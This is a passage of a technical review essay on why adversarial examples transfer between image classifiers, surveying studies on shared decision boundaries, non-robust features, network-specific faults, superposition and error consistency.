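By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared cosines between g and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so no more than 1/α² of those directions can each have a cosine of at least α. Tramèr and colleagues showed how to construct a set of this size, rounded down to a whole number and limited to the number of dimensions. If a step along the gradient raises the loss five times as much as necessary, α is 0.2 and 25 perpendicular directions can each raise the loss enough.

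They tried this on a pair of fully connected networks, where every unit takes input from the whole previous layer, and on a pair of convolutional networks. The table gives averages per digit.

| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the receiver | Random mixtures of the directions that fool the source | Random mixtures that fool the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
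| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The fully connected networks shared more than half of the directions, while the convolutional networks shared about one in seven. The steps were also large, equivalent to a root mean square change of about 46 brightness levels. Another method searched only the region where the source network is exactly linear. Of the adversarial examples it found, 17% transferred, compared with 95% for a single step along the gradient. So the two networks share broad directions much more than precise adversarial examples.

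*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) confirms that these weak areas are broad. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures, Paiton and colleagues found the direction in which the boundary was nearest, then the nearest direction at right angles to that one, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, which contradicts the older idea that adversarial examples are isolated. Training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than network design did, although the main comparison covers only two related designs. This fits the claim that networks with standard training have something in common. But Paiton and colleagues examined each network separately, and two networks can have equally close boundaries in different directions.

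Tramèr and colleagues compared the boundaries of different models. Starting from each test digit, they moved along a straight line in steps of 0.05 and noted where each model changed its answer. For two neural networks, on a line towards an adversarial example, the source model's boundary was 1.64 away on average and the gap between the two boundaries was 0.32. The sum, 1.96, is well within the attack's limit of 5. The gap was much larger when the source was a support vector machine, which the researchers attribute to how they implemented it.

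For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close together along lines towards an ordinary digit of another class and towards random inputs. The models had therefore learned to divide the input space in similar ways overall, and their shared weak directions were one consequence.

### A direction that needs no source model

The most direct evidence on where a shared direction comes from is an attack that Tramèr and colleagues built without using any classifier. They took the MNIST 3s and 7s and computed half the difference between the average pictures of the two classes:

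δ = ½(average 7 − average 3)

They then moved each 3 along δ, towards the average 7, and each 7 the opposite way. This should work against any linear classifier, whatever its weights w. The average scores of the two classes differ by 2w·δ, so moving one class by δ towards the other takes its average score to the midpoint between them. If the class averages are close together, the move is small.

We can treat a neural network as a feature map φ (all the layers but the last) followed by a linear classifier. Tramèr and colleagues proved that the same shift will fool the network on some inputs if two conditions hold. The last layer's weights must point roughly along the difference between the class averages in feature space, and φ must turn the shift in the picture into a shift mostly in that direction.

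The proof wrongly gives 1 − Δ as the largest factor by which the sideways part of the shift can work against the attack. Here Δ is the cosine of the angle between the weights and the difference between the class averages. By Pythagoras's theorem, the factor should be √(1 − Δ²), which is larger, so the condition should be stricter. For the linear model, where Δ = 0.55, the correct factor is 0.84 rather than 0.45. The experimental results do not depend on the proof.

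| Model | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Accuracy after a shift of length 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic (also uses products of pairs of pixels) | 99.3% | 51% |
| Deep neural network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Shifting images of digits in one fixed direction, computed by averaging pictures, lowers the accuracy of all four models, although a person can still read the digits. We can explain this without assuming that the models share an accident of training. The convolutional network is affected least, and it is also the only model that did not meet the proof's condition on φ.

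### Two accurate models with different weaknesses

Tramèr and colleagues then tested the general hypothesis that if two models are both accurate and vulnerable to adversarial examples, examples built on one will transfer to the other. That hypothesis is close to the principle behind the LessWrong comment, and they found a case where it fails.

In one experiment, a linear and a quadratic model both classified pictures of 3s and 7s with over 98% accuracy, and adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. The researchers then allowed pixels to have negative values and altered two pixels in the centre of every picture. In a 3, one was positive and the other negative, while in a 7 both had the same sign.

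Neither pixel predicts the class by itself, so a linear model, which adds up each pixel's separate contribution, can't learn the class from them. Their product predicts the class perfectly, and the quadratic model can use products. After training on the altered digits, both models were still easy to fool. The usual gradient attack fooled the linear model, but to fool the quadratic model, the attacker had to change the signs of the centre pixels so that they indicated the other class. Neither attack worked on the other model, and fooling both required both changes.

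The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real one behaves the same way. But it shows that two models can both be accurate and vulnerable without sharing a weakness. To share one, they must also rely on similar patterns, and a difference in what they can compute may be enough to prevent that.

*A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) proves that transferable directions exist for large classes of two-layer ReLU networks, but also gives an example of two linear classifiers whose natural attack directions do not transfer.

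### What makes an attack transfer well?

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, extended the reasoning of the linear example to other models. An attack with a Euclidean budget ε moves the picture along the source model's gradient. If the receiving model's loss is nearly straight over that distance, it rises by about

ε · cos θ · ‖∇ₓ L_R‖

where L_R is the receiving model's loss and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The cosine measures gradient alignment, and the last term measures how sensitive the receiving model is to changes in the picture.

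A third factor, which concerns the source model alone, is how much its loss on a given input varies when it is trained on different samples of the data. An attack with many steps climbs the source's loss towards a peak. If training on a different sample would have put that peak elsewhere, the receiving model may not have it. Demontis and colleagues therefore measured this variation. The less the loss varies, the better the attack should transfer.

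They tested the three factors on MNIST 8s and 9s, using separate sets of 5,900 digits to train the source and receiving models. The models were mostly simple, such as logistic regressions, support vector machines and small neural networks. For each method they trained one model with strong and one with weak regularisation, a constraint that favours smoother functions.

The results agreed with the analysis. Strongly regularised models were harder to fool and had smaller gradients. They were also better sources of transferable attacks, because their losses varied less between training samples. Attacks transferred better between models whose gradients were more closely aligned. Cutting the source model's training data to a fifth made surprisingly little difference. The sensitivity measure can compare two support vector machines, but not a support vector machine with a neural network.

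These results are correlations, but *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) varied the alignment deliberately. It trained 16 pairs of LeNets, small convolutional networks, on MNIST, pushing the gradients to be parallel in eight pairs and perpendicular in the other eight. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. Alignment therefore affects transfer, at least in small networks on an easy task.

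Transfer between large networks is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues compared the gradients of their five ImageNet networks and found that the cosine of the angle between them was close to 0 for every pair, even though adversarial examples transferred well between the networks. They concluded that aligned weights do not explain transfer between ImageNet models.

A cosine close to 0 can still be large enough for an attack to transfer. Changes of less than 2 brightness levels were enough to fool the source network, while the attacks that transferred used about 23. If the receiving network's boundary was about as close along its own gradient, the linear example requires a cosine of only 2/23, or about 0.09, which is an angle of 85°. In a space of 150,000 dimensions, the average size of a chance cosine is 0.002, so 0.09 is more than 40 times larger. This estimate is rough because boundaries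 can curve a good deal over such distances, but it shows that nearly perpendicular gradients do not rule out a shared direction.

Liu and colleagues also drew the boundaries on the flat slice where they had counted the classes. The regions that the networks labelled correctly had closely matching outlines, but VGG-16's region had a small hole where only VGG-16 was wrong. An attack that stops in the hole needs only a small change but fools no other network, while one that continues past the outer edge may fool several. A gradient computed at the original photograph describes only the immediate surroundings, so it may not reflect the agreement further out.

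The pixels in all these pictures can change by tiny amounts, unlike the points on a Go board, but the same methods also work on inputs that can't. Demontis and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious Android apps, which represent each app as a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for a certain permission. The attacker could only add features, up to 30 out of 5,000, and the main findings were the same. On similar data, Tramèr and colleagues shifted apps along the difference between the class averages, changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average. Accuracy fell from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network. Transfer therefore doesn't depend on tiny changes to continuous values, but these attacks still alter only a few features of an ordinary input, unlike a ring of stones in Go.

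### Attacks on the input and attacks inside the network

Two networks can share weak directions in the space of pictures even if they represent pictures quite differently internally. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction between inputs and representations to explain why some attacks transfer and others do not. It compares ordinary attacks, which change the input, with attacks that change a network's representation, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next.

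Their mathematical model has two networks that give the same answer to every input. The first turns an input x into a representation φ(x) with H numbers and multiplies it by weights w:

f(x) = w·φ(x)

The second rotates the representation and adjusts the weights to compensate. With Q as the rotation, it uses Q⁻¹φ(x) and Qᵀw, and the two rotations cancel:

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·φ(x)

Any change to the input then affects both networks equally, so every attack on the input transfers perfectly. Suppose an attacker instead adds a vector d to the representation. The first network's output changes by w·d, but the second's changes by w·(Qd), because its weights are set for rotated coordinates. The most effective d against the first network points along w. If Q is a random rotation, the effect of this d on the second network is equally likely to have the same sign or the opposite one, and its average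 size is √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first. This is the same formula as for chance cosines, and it gives about 3.5% for a representation of 512 numbers.

To test the idea on trained networks, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy. The networks differed only in their random seeds. The researchers took 20 pictures from one class and computed a single change to move all of them into another chosen class. They applied the change either to the pictures or to the representations at one of four layers.

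The changes to the pictures worked about as well on other networks as on the source network, or slightly less well. The changes to the representations worked on the source but rarely on other networks, except at the first layer, where an attack occasionally transferred to some extent. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the networks' representations have not yet diverged as much at that layer.

The contrast is clear, but the success of the picture attacks is weaker evidence of a shared weakness than it seems. The attacks used maximum-norm budgets from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest budget lets every value change by about 64 of 256 brightness levels, and the largest lets the attacker replace the picture entirely. Changes that large could draw real features of the chosen class, in which case a person might choose that class too.

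Representation attacks can transfer between models whose internal coordinates match. Gupta and colleagues trained one language model further on three datasets and saved it at several stages. Attacks on the internal representation of the prompt often transferred between these versions, whose representations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9. The attacks mostly failed to transfer between independently developed models, where the average was below 0.05.

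The LessWrong commenter had also cited findings that separately trained networks learn similar internal representations. In the rotation model, attacks on the input transfer even between networks with different internal coordinates, as long as the networks receive the same inputs and compute similar functions of them. Go engines all receive the same board, and an opponent can affect them only through its moves. Different internal coordinates therefore cannot explain why the adversary that beat KataGo did poorly against other engines. The engines must differ in what they compute, for instance in which moves they prefer.

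The rotation model assumes that the two networks compute the same function, so it cannot explain why real networks come to compute similar ones. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation. Two accurate classifiers agree on most ordinary pictures because both have learned the right answers. It is less obvious why they also agree on altered pictures that neither saw in training. The MNIST averages suggest one reason, since the direction that fooled all four models was present in the digits before anyone trained a classifier on them.

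## Do shared weaknesses come from the data or from the networks?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, a team at MIT proposed that photographs, like the handwritten digits, already contain the patterns that attacks exploit. If so, the weakness comes from the data, and other networks trained on the same data should have it too. Alternatively, an adversarial example may exploit a fault in one network, such as an accident of its random starting weights, in which case there is no reason to expect the same fault in other networks.

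### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

The MIT team calls any function f that turns a picture into a number a feature. They take two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and rescale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

Here E is the average over the data. A feature is robustly useful if the correlation survives the most damaging change δ that the budget allows for each picture:

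E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but an attacker can push the second average below zero so that the feature points to the wrong class.

A linear feature shows where the difference comes from. Take a direction in the space of pictures along which the data have a standard deviation of σ, and let f be the position along that direction, measured from the average and divided by σ. A step of Euclidean length ε against the label lowers y · f by ε/σ for every picture, so the second average becomes

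ρ − ε/σ

Suppose ρ and ε are both 0.5. A feature with σ = 5, perhaps overall brightness, keeps a value of 0.4, while one with σ = 0.1, perhaps a faint texture, drops to −4.5. The fragile features are therefore the ones that vary little between ordinary pictures. The MIT team proves a related result for two classes that form bell-shaped clouds of points. For a given total variance, an attack does the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction.

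Standard training favors features only for how much they lower the loss, so if the faint texture lowers it as much as the brightness does, the network will learn to use both.

### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, the MIT team trained networks on pictures whose labels would look wrong to a person. For each training picture, they chose a new class and changed the picture slightly, by at most 0.5 in Euclidean distance for CIFAR-10, so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would assign it to that class. The network might now classify a picture of a dog as a frog, although it still looked like a dog, and the team would label it "frog". They then trained a new network from scratch on these relabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

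In one version they chose each new class at random. In the other, they replaced each class with the next one on the list, so all dogs were labelled "frog" and all cats "deer". The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test pictures.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, grouped into nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
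| Altered pictures, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10%. Visible hints left by the attack may have slightly raised the figures for random labels, since Gabriel Goh found that a network can gain a little accuracy from such hints. The shifted labels rule this out, because a network that learned the visible shapes in that collection would call real dogs "frogs" and get almost everything wrong. Only the faint changes that had made the first network answer "frog" could teach the new one to recognise frogs, so photos of real frogs must contain the same patterns.

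The new network gave the shifted answer for only 16.2% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. When an adversarially trained network made the changes, the new network gave the shifted answer for 65.5% of pictures and the correct one for 5.8%, so this time it had learned the visible shapes.

### Taking the fragile patterns out

The team also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training picture x, they started from a different picture chosen at random and changed it until an adversarially trained network represented it almost as it represented x. With g for the network's last internal layer, they searched for the picture x_r that makes

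‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖

as small as possible, and gave it the label of x. Anything in x that the adversarially trained network ignored should then be missing from x_r. As a control they built a second dataset in the same way from a network with standard training. They then used standard training on both.

| CIFAR-10 network | Unaltered pictures | Attack with ε = 0.25 | Attack with ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
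| Standard training, ordinary data | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, ordinary data | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard training, data filtered by the adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard training, data filtered by the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised accuracy under the weaker attack from about 4% to 48%. Other architectures gave the same results when trained on the filtered pictures, so the pictures did not simply encode the first network's weights.

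This result is less certain than the one with the wrong labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks trained on datasets filtered by the same method are largely non-robust under AutoAttack, the bundle of attacks that Mamede and colleagues used on deepfake detectors. The MIT team had tried up to 2,500 steps of PGD, and accuracy levelled off at about 48%. The two findings may both be right, because a network can withstand one attack or budget and fail under another, but in that case the filter does not remove every fragile pattern.

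### Why the same data would lead to the same failures

If photographs contain useful but fragile patterns, we should expect networks trained on them to share weaknesses. A pattern that predicts the label in one large sample will also predict it in another sample from the same source, so two networks can learn it from different pictures and different starting weights. An attack on one network reverses the patterns that network uses, which also misleads any other network that uses them in a similar way. The MIT team suggests that this is why Tramèr and colleagues found directions that fool two networks at once.

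The argument assumes that the second network can learn the pattern. In the dataset where Tramèr and colleagues altered two pixels, a linear model could not learn the pattern, and the attacks did not transfer. If the MIT team's account is right, then, transfer should depend on architecture. They tested this on five architectures. They trained each one on the shifted-label pictures made with ResNet-50 and measured its accuracy on ordinary pictures. Separately, they trained each one in the standard way and counted how often adversarial examples built on ResNet-50 fooled it.

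The architectures that learned more from the altered pictures were also easier to fool, and the same was true for targeted attacks. We would expect this if transfer comes from learning the same fragile patterns. But this is a correlation across five architectures and one source network, and general similarity to ResNet-50 could also produce it.

### Adversarial examples that fool only one network

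Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples are faults of one network. An ordinary attack follows the gradient, which tends to bring in real patterns of the target class. A change from "dog" to "plane", for instance, may make the picture bluer because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, Nakkiran attacked one ResNet18, f, while keeping ten others, f₁ to f₁₀, on the correct answer. The attack lowers

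L(f, x′, t) + (1/10) · Σᵢ L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where t is the target class and y the correct one. Nakkiran then tried the altered CIFAR-10 pictures on a freshly trained ResNet18 that had played no part in the attack. Success here means that a network gives the target class.

| Attack | Budget | Success on the source | Success on the new network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255, maximum norm | 99.6% | 52.1% |
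| Nakkiran's attack | 8/255, maximum norm | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD | 2.5, Euclidean norm | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 2.5, Euclidean norm | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Some changes within the same perturbation budget thus fool most new networks, while others fool almost none. The examples that did not transfer were also useless for training. When Nakkiran repeated the shifted-label experiment with them, the new network recognised fewer than 3% of ordinary pictures and gave the shifted answer for more than 70%.

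The second term in the formula probably exaggerates the contrast, because it rewards any change that makes the other ten networks more confident in the correct class, and such a change will also protect a new network. The experiment shows that faults specific to a single network exist and are easy to find, but it can't show how much they contribute to ordinary attacks.

In another example, the weakness cannot come from a fragile pattern in the data. The pictures are all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple rule based on brightness still works when every pixel changes by up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels. A change of 0.01 then changed its classification of almost every test picture, although the network had been robust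 after one pass through the data. Networks trained on different samples would memorise different mislabelled pictures, so they need not share this weakness.

Nakkiran also calls the MIT team's definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. For any robust feature, one can define another function that has the same value on every real picture but changes sharply a tiny step away. Under the definition, this function is a non-robust feature of the data, even though the data have not changed. The MIT team had conceded that their definition admits artificial features of this sort. They rely on the wrong-label experiment to rule these out, since a network could not learn to recognise real frogs from changes that have nothing to do with frogs.

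In their published reply, they accept Nakkiran's examples. They write that they meant only that useful features exist that are at least partly responsible for adversarial examples, not that all adversarial examples come from such features. Repairing the faults of individual networks would therefore not eliminate adversarial examples. They also added Nakkiran's dataset to their comparison of five architectures, and it fell on the same trend line, because a new network learned almost nothing from the examples and they also hardly transferred. They see this as further support for the link between transfer and shared features.

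The reply is less convincing when it stresses that a network trained on the shifted-label pictures follows the faint patterns more than the visible shapes. That was true of the MIT team's network, but in Nakkiran's repetition with ordinary PGD and the maximum norm, the new network gave the correct answer for 23.7% of pictures and the shifted one for 40.4%. Which signal a network mainly follows evidently depends on the attack and its budget.

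The exchange leaves it hard to infer from a flaw in one network whether another shares it. Weaknesses that come from the data should recur in other networks, unlike faults of a single network, but the clearest way to tell the two apart is to see whether they recur.

### Does another training objective find the same patterns?

All the networks in these experiments learned to predict labels. Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are also useful to networks trained on pictures without labels, and tried three training methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two altered copies of one picture. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches of a picture, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove added noise.

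They used the MIT team's method to extract robust and non-robust features from classifiers, which gave two datasets for each image collection. After training a network on one of these without labels, they fitted a linear classifier to its representations and measured the accuracy. Some methods do better than others even on ordinary pictures, so they defined

relative usefulness = accuracy with the extracted features / accuracy with ordinary pictures

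and scored each kind of feature by its lowest value over the three methods and ordinary supervised training. Robust features were nearly as useful as ordinary pictures throughout. Non-robust features worked well in supervised training but were "hardly usable" with the other three methods. Adversarial examples also hardly transferred between networks trained by different methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that belong to one way of training.

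The patterns may still be present in real photographs despite their loss of usefulness. Without labels, nothing in training connects a faint pattern with a class, so a network may well represent more prominent content instead. Li and colleagues had also extracted the patterns from supervised classifiers, which gave supervised training an advantage. The poor transfer between methods is more direct evidence that two networks can learn from the same photographs and still have different weaknesses if their training objectives lead them to use different patterns.

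### Are the fragile patterns parts of the visible ones?

A fragile pattern might be an artefact of how somebody collected a dataset, in which case only networks trained on that dataset should learn it. It might instead be a small part of a real object, such as a cat's whiskers, which a network could learn from almost any photographs of cats.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that many fragile patterns look meaningless by themselves but are entangled with larger patterns that people recognise. To test this, they trained networks on the MIT team's altered pictures with wrong labels, so that only non-robust features were useful. They then tested the networks on pictures filtered through an adversarially trained network, in which only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, the networks would do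 no better than chance.

| Training labels | Filtered CIFAR-10 pictures | Filtered nine-class ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21–23% | 24–31% |
| Shifted | 11–14% | 22–24% |
| Guessing | 10% | 11% |

The ranges cover filtering networks trained against attacks of four different strengths. All the scores are above chance, though the score for shifted labels on CIFAR-10 is only slightly above it. The shifted-label version is the stricter test, because any visible shapes the network has learned lower its score.

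The test works only if the filtered pictures contain no fragile patterns of their own. Li and colleagues' AutoAttack result casts doubt on this. If some get through the filter, a network can recognise them directly and score above chance without entanglement. Springer and colleagues also predicted from their hypothesis that adversarially trained networks make better source models for attacks, and their experiments supported this prediction.

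### Overlapping features inside the network

A more recent account attributes fragility to the way a network stores its features. A layer that outputs n numbers has room for n perpendicular directions, so it can keep n features completely separate. Networks appear to represent many more features than that by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. If feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the layer's output is h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. The network reads off feature j as

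vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because an ordinary picture activates few features at once, but an attacker can make it large by activating many. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising each by 0.05 raises the reading for j by 0.5.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether networks are easier to attack when they store features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. They used small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then restore them. When they made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them in superposition and generally became easier to attack. Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a full-size network, so the evidence there is indirect. In a ResNet18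 trained on ImageNet, they used sparse autoencoders, which try to separate a layer's output into individual features. Adversarial images made with PGD, a multi-step attack, activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as ordinary pictures did, while those made with a one-step attack activated only 1.02 times as many.

Gorton and Lewis also suggest why attacks transfer. Networks tend to overlap features that rarely occur together, because such features seldom interfere on real data. Two networks trained on the same data should therefore develop similar overlaps, and an attack that exploits them should work on both. Gorton and Lewis did not test this.

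Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, did so on an artificial task. The input lists the evidence for each of several classes, and the network must name the class with the most evidence. It first has to squeeze the input through a layer with fewer numbers than there are classes. If the matrix W turns the input into that layer's output, and wₛ and wₜ are the directions from which the network reads the correct class s and the target class t, the most efficient attack is proportional to

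Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

The changes PGD found had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. When the layer had as many numbers as classes, so that no overlap was necessary, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

The researchers then trained networks that differed only in their random seeds and varied which classes tended to have evidence at the same time.

| Evidence for different classes | Overlaps in different networks | Transfer rate |
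|---|---|---|
| Occurs independently | Very different | 5% |
| Occurs in fixed pairs | Partly alike | 33% |
| Tends to occur in neighbouring classes, arranged in a circle | Nearly identical | 98% |

In the first row, attacks hardly transferred between networks with the same design, the same objective and the same kind of data, so similar training does not always lead to the same failures. The data did not favour any particular arrangement, so each network settled on its own arrangement. Rotating an arrangement alone makes no difference to attacks on the input, as in the model of Gupta and colleagues.

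Real photographs seem to constrain the arrangement strongly. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on four image collections and measured how much the directions for each pair of classes overlapped. The pattern of overlaps was similar across random seeds, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99, and similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to lie close together. If the superposition account is right, adversarial examples should transfer well between such networks.

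It is less clear how much superposition contributes to ordinary attacks. An attack that turns a truck into a car also raises or lowers the scores of other classes, and researchers used the overlaps to predict these changes. When the last layer represented CIFAR-10's ten classes with only two numbers, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of pictures correctly. With ten numbers, the correlation was 0.16. It rose to 0.79 without a narrow layer when the researchers strongly penalised large weights, which made the network use fewer dimensions. They claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary.

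This account differs from the MIT team's on how much the data and the network each contribute. The same pattern can be robust in a network that gives it a separate direction and fragile in one where its direction overlaps with others. The data still matter because they influence which features overlap, but the amount of room in the network matters too.

### When the data, the objective or the architecture changes

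These accounts lead to different expectations about which models will share attacks.

| Source of the weakness | Different data | Different training objective | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile patterns in the data | Shared if the same patterns predict the labels | Shared if the objective rewards the same patterns | Shared if both architectures can learn them |
| Fragile parts of visible objects | Shared if the same objects appear | Often shared, if both objectives require learning the objects | Shared if both architectures can learn them |
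| Overlapping features | Shared if the same features occur together | Shared if both networks need the same features | Less often shared if one network has much more room |
| Fault of one network | Not shared | Not shared | Not shared |

Li and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, which counts against the second row as a general explanation. Networks that fill in hidden patches or remove noise also have to learn what objects look like, so if entangled patterns were the general cause, more of the attacks should have transferred.

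The results of Mamede and colleagues are hard to explain by data alone. With one of their two attacks, sharing a network design helped transfer far more than sharing training pictures did. This is compatible with the data account if each design favours some patterns over others, and with the superposition account if each design leads to its own overlaps. Under either account, knowing that two networks learned the same task is not enough to predict whether an attack will transfer between them.

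The digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues suggest that shared weaknesses come from both the data and the networks. Only the larger changes to the images transferred well between networks trained on separate halves of the data. Both halves contain much the same patterns, so a weakness that came only from the data should have transferred better even with the smallest changes. The smallest changes probably exploit many quirks of the source network.

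Each Go engine learns from its own games, so the first three accounts would predict a shared weakness only if the separate sets of games teach the networks similar patterns. These accounts also attribute failures to patterns that appear often enough in training for a network to learn them. But a network may misjudge rings because it has had little chance to learn about them.

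## Do classifiers make the same mistakes, or only fail on the same images?

Which wrong label a network outputs is a clue to why it failed. Suppose an attack adds a fragile "frog" pattern to a picture of a dog. A network that has learned the pattern should classify the picture as a frog, while a network that the alteration merely disrupts could output any label.

### Wrong answers to altered pictures

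Waseda and colleagues trained five convolutional designs on CIFAR-10, three times each, then attacked pictures that every network classified correctly and recorded the wrong answers. When a picture altered to fool one network also fooled another, both usually gave the same wrong class. Pairs of networks with more transfer also made more of these shared mistakes, with a correlation above 0.99. Some of that correlation is automatic, because the transfer count includes the shared mistakes.

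The table shows one of their tests, on 5,000 pictures, with ResNet-18 as the source network and VGG-16 as the receiving network. The attacks were targeted, with a random target class for each picture.

| Networks used to build the attack | Pictures that fooled ResNet-18 | VGG-16 correct | VGG-16 wrong, different class | VGG-16 wrong, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4,586 | 3,910 | 250 | 426 |
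| ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 | 3,012 | 1,954 | 216 | 842 |

In the first row, VGG-16 was wrong on only 15% of the pictures that fooled ResNet-18, but in 63% of those cases it gave the same wrong class. Picking one of the nine wrong classes at random would match 11% of the time. Natural resemblances between classes, such as cats and dogs, can't explain much of the agreement either, because the attack's target class was chosen at random. When the attack also had to fool DenseNet-121, VGG-16 was wrong on 35% of the pictures and gave the same wrong class in 80% of those cases.

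In a harder test with 100 types of aircraft, Waseda and colleagues found that VGG-16 repeated ResNet-18's mistake in 6.0% to 9.8% of the cases where a targeted attack fooled it, compared with about 1% if it had chosen a wrong type at random. Untargeted attacks produced more agreement, and when the two networks chose different wrong types, these tended to come from the same manufacturer. But an untargeted attack can push a picture towards the most similar aircraft, which any network might confuse with the right one, so the targeted figures are better evidence of shared patterns.

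Even two networks with the same design and starting weights made different mistakes on about 20% of the altered pictures in one test. They differed only in random details of training, such as the order of the pictures. Altering the pictures more made the networks share more mistakes, but didn't reduce the number of different ones. Attacks that search for the smallest change that fools the source network hardly transferred at all, even to a checkpoint of the same network saved at the 80th of 100 passes through the data. Transfer between checkpoints was also poor in Go, where the adversary that beat KataGo did poorly against other KataGo checkpoints.

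*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* had attributed the same mistakes in two networks to non-robust features, fragile patterns that both networks use. Waseda and colleagues extended this explanation to different mistakes by proposing that one altered image can contain non-robust features of several classes, which networks can weight differently.

To test this, they altered CIFAR-10 training pictures so that ResNet-18 would assign each one a randomly chosen class and VGG-16 would assign it another. This worked for 95% of the pictures. They then repeated the MIT team's wrong-label experiment on the altered pictures, labelling them with the classes chosen for one of the two networks. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on ordinary pictures.

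| Labels used for training | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Classes chosen for ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| Classes chosen for VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |

Guessing gives 10%. Because both sets of labels taught a new VGG-16 to recognise ordinary pictures, the same altered pictures must have contained useful patterns of both classes. The 10.2% is only negligibly better than guessing, though Waseda and colleagues also count it as better. It is unclear why the network that scored 10.2% learned nothing. When they repeated the experiment but attacked two VGG-16s, a new ResNet-18 reached 63.5% with the labels for one and 11.0% with the labels for the other. The cause is therefore probably not that ResNets can't learn the patterns VGG-16 uses.

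A small example shows how weighting alone can prevent transfer. Suppose a picture contains four fragile patterns, each of which counts as +1 for the correct class. Network A multiplies them by 1, 2, 3 and 4, and network B by 4, 3, 2 and 1, so both reach a total of 10. An attack then reverses the first two patterns:

A: −1 − 2 + 3 + 4 = 4

B: −4 − 3 + 2 + 1 = −4

A is still right and B is now wrong, although both use the same four patterns. Waseda and colleagues prove the same result for many noisy features and two classifiers, each more than 99% accurate on unaltered data. So two networks can share every weakness in this sense and still respond differently to the same attack.

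### Errors on unaltered pictures

Attackers choose their pictures to cause errors, so their results may exaggerate how alike two networks are. Errors on ordinary pictures avoid this problem, provided that error consistency, κ, corrects them for chance agreement. Two models that are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of pictures by chance, so if they actually agree on 84%,

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

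Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the pictures. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been 62%. Putting these two averages into the formula gives a κ of about 0.6. Mania and colleagues used this similarity to explain why researchers could reuse the same test pictures for years without getting misleading results, since similar models offer fewer independent chances to fit the test set by luck.

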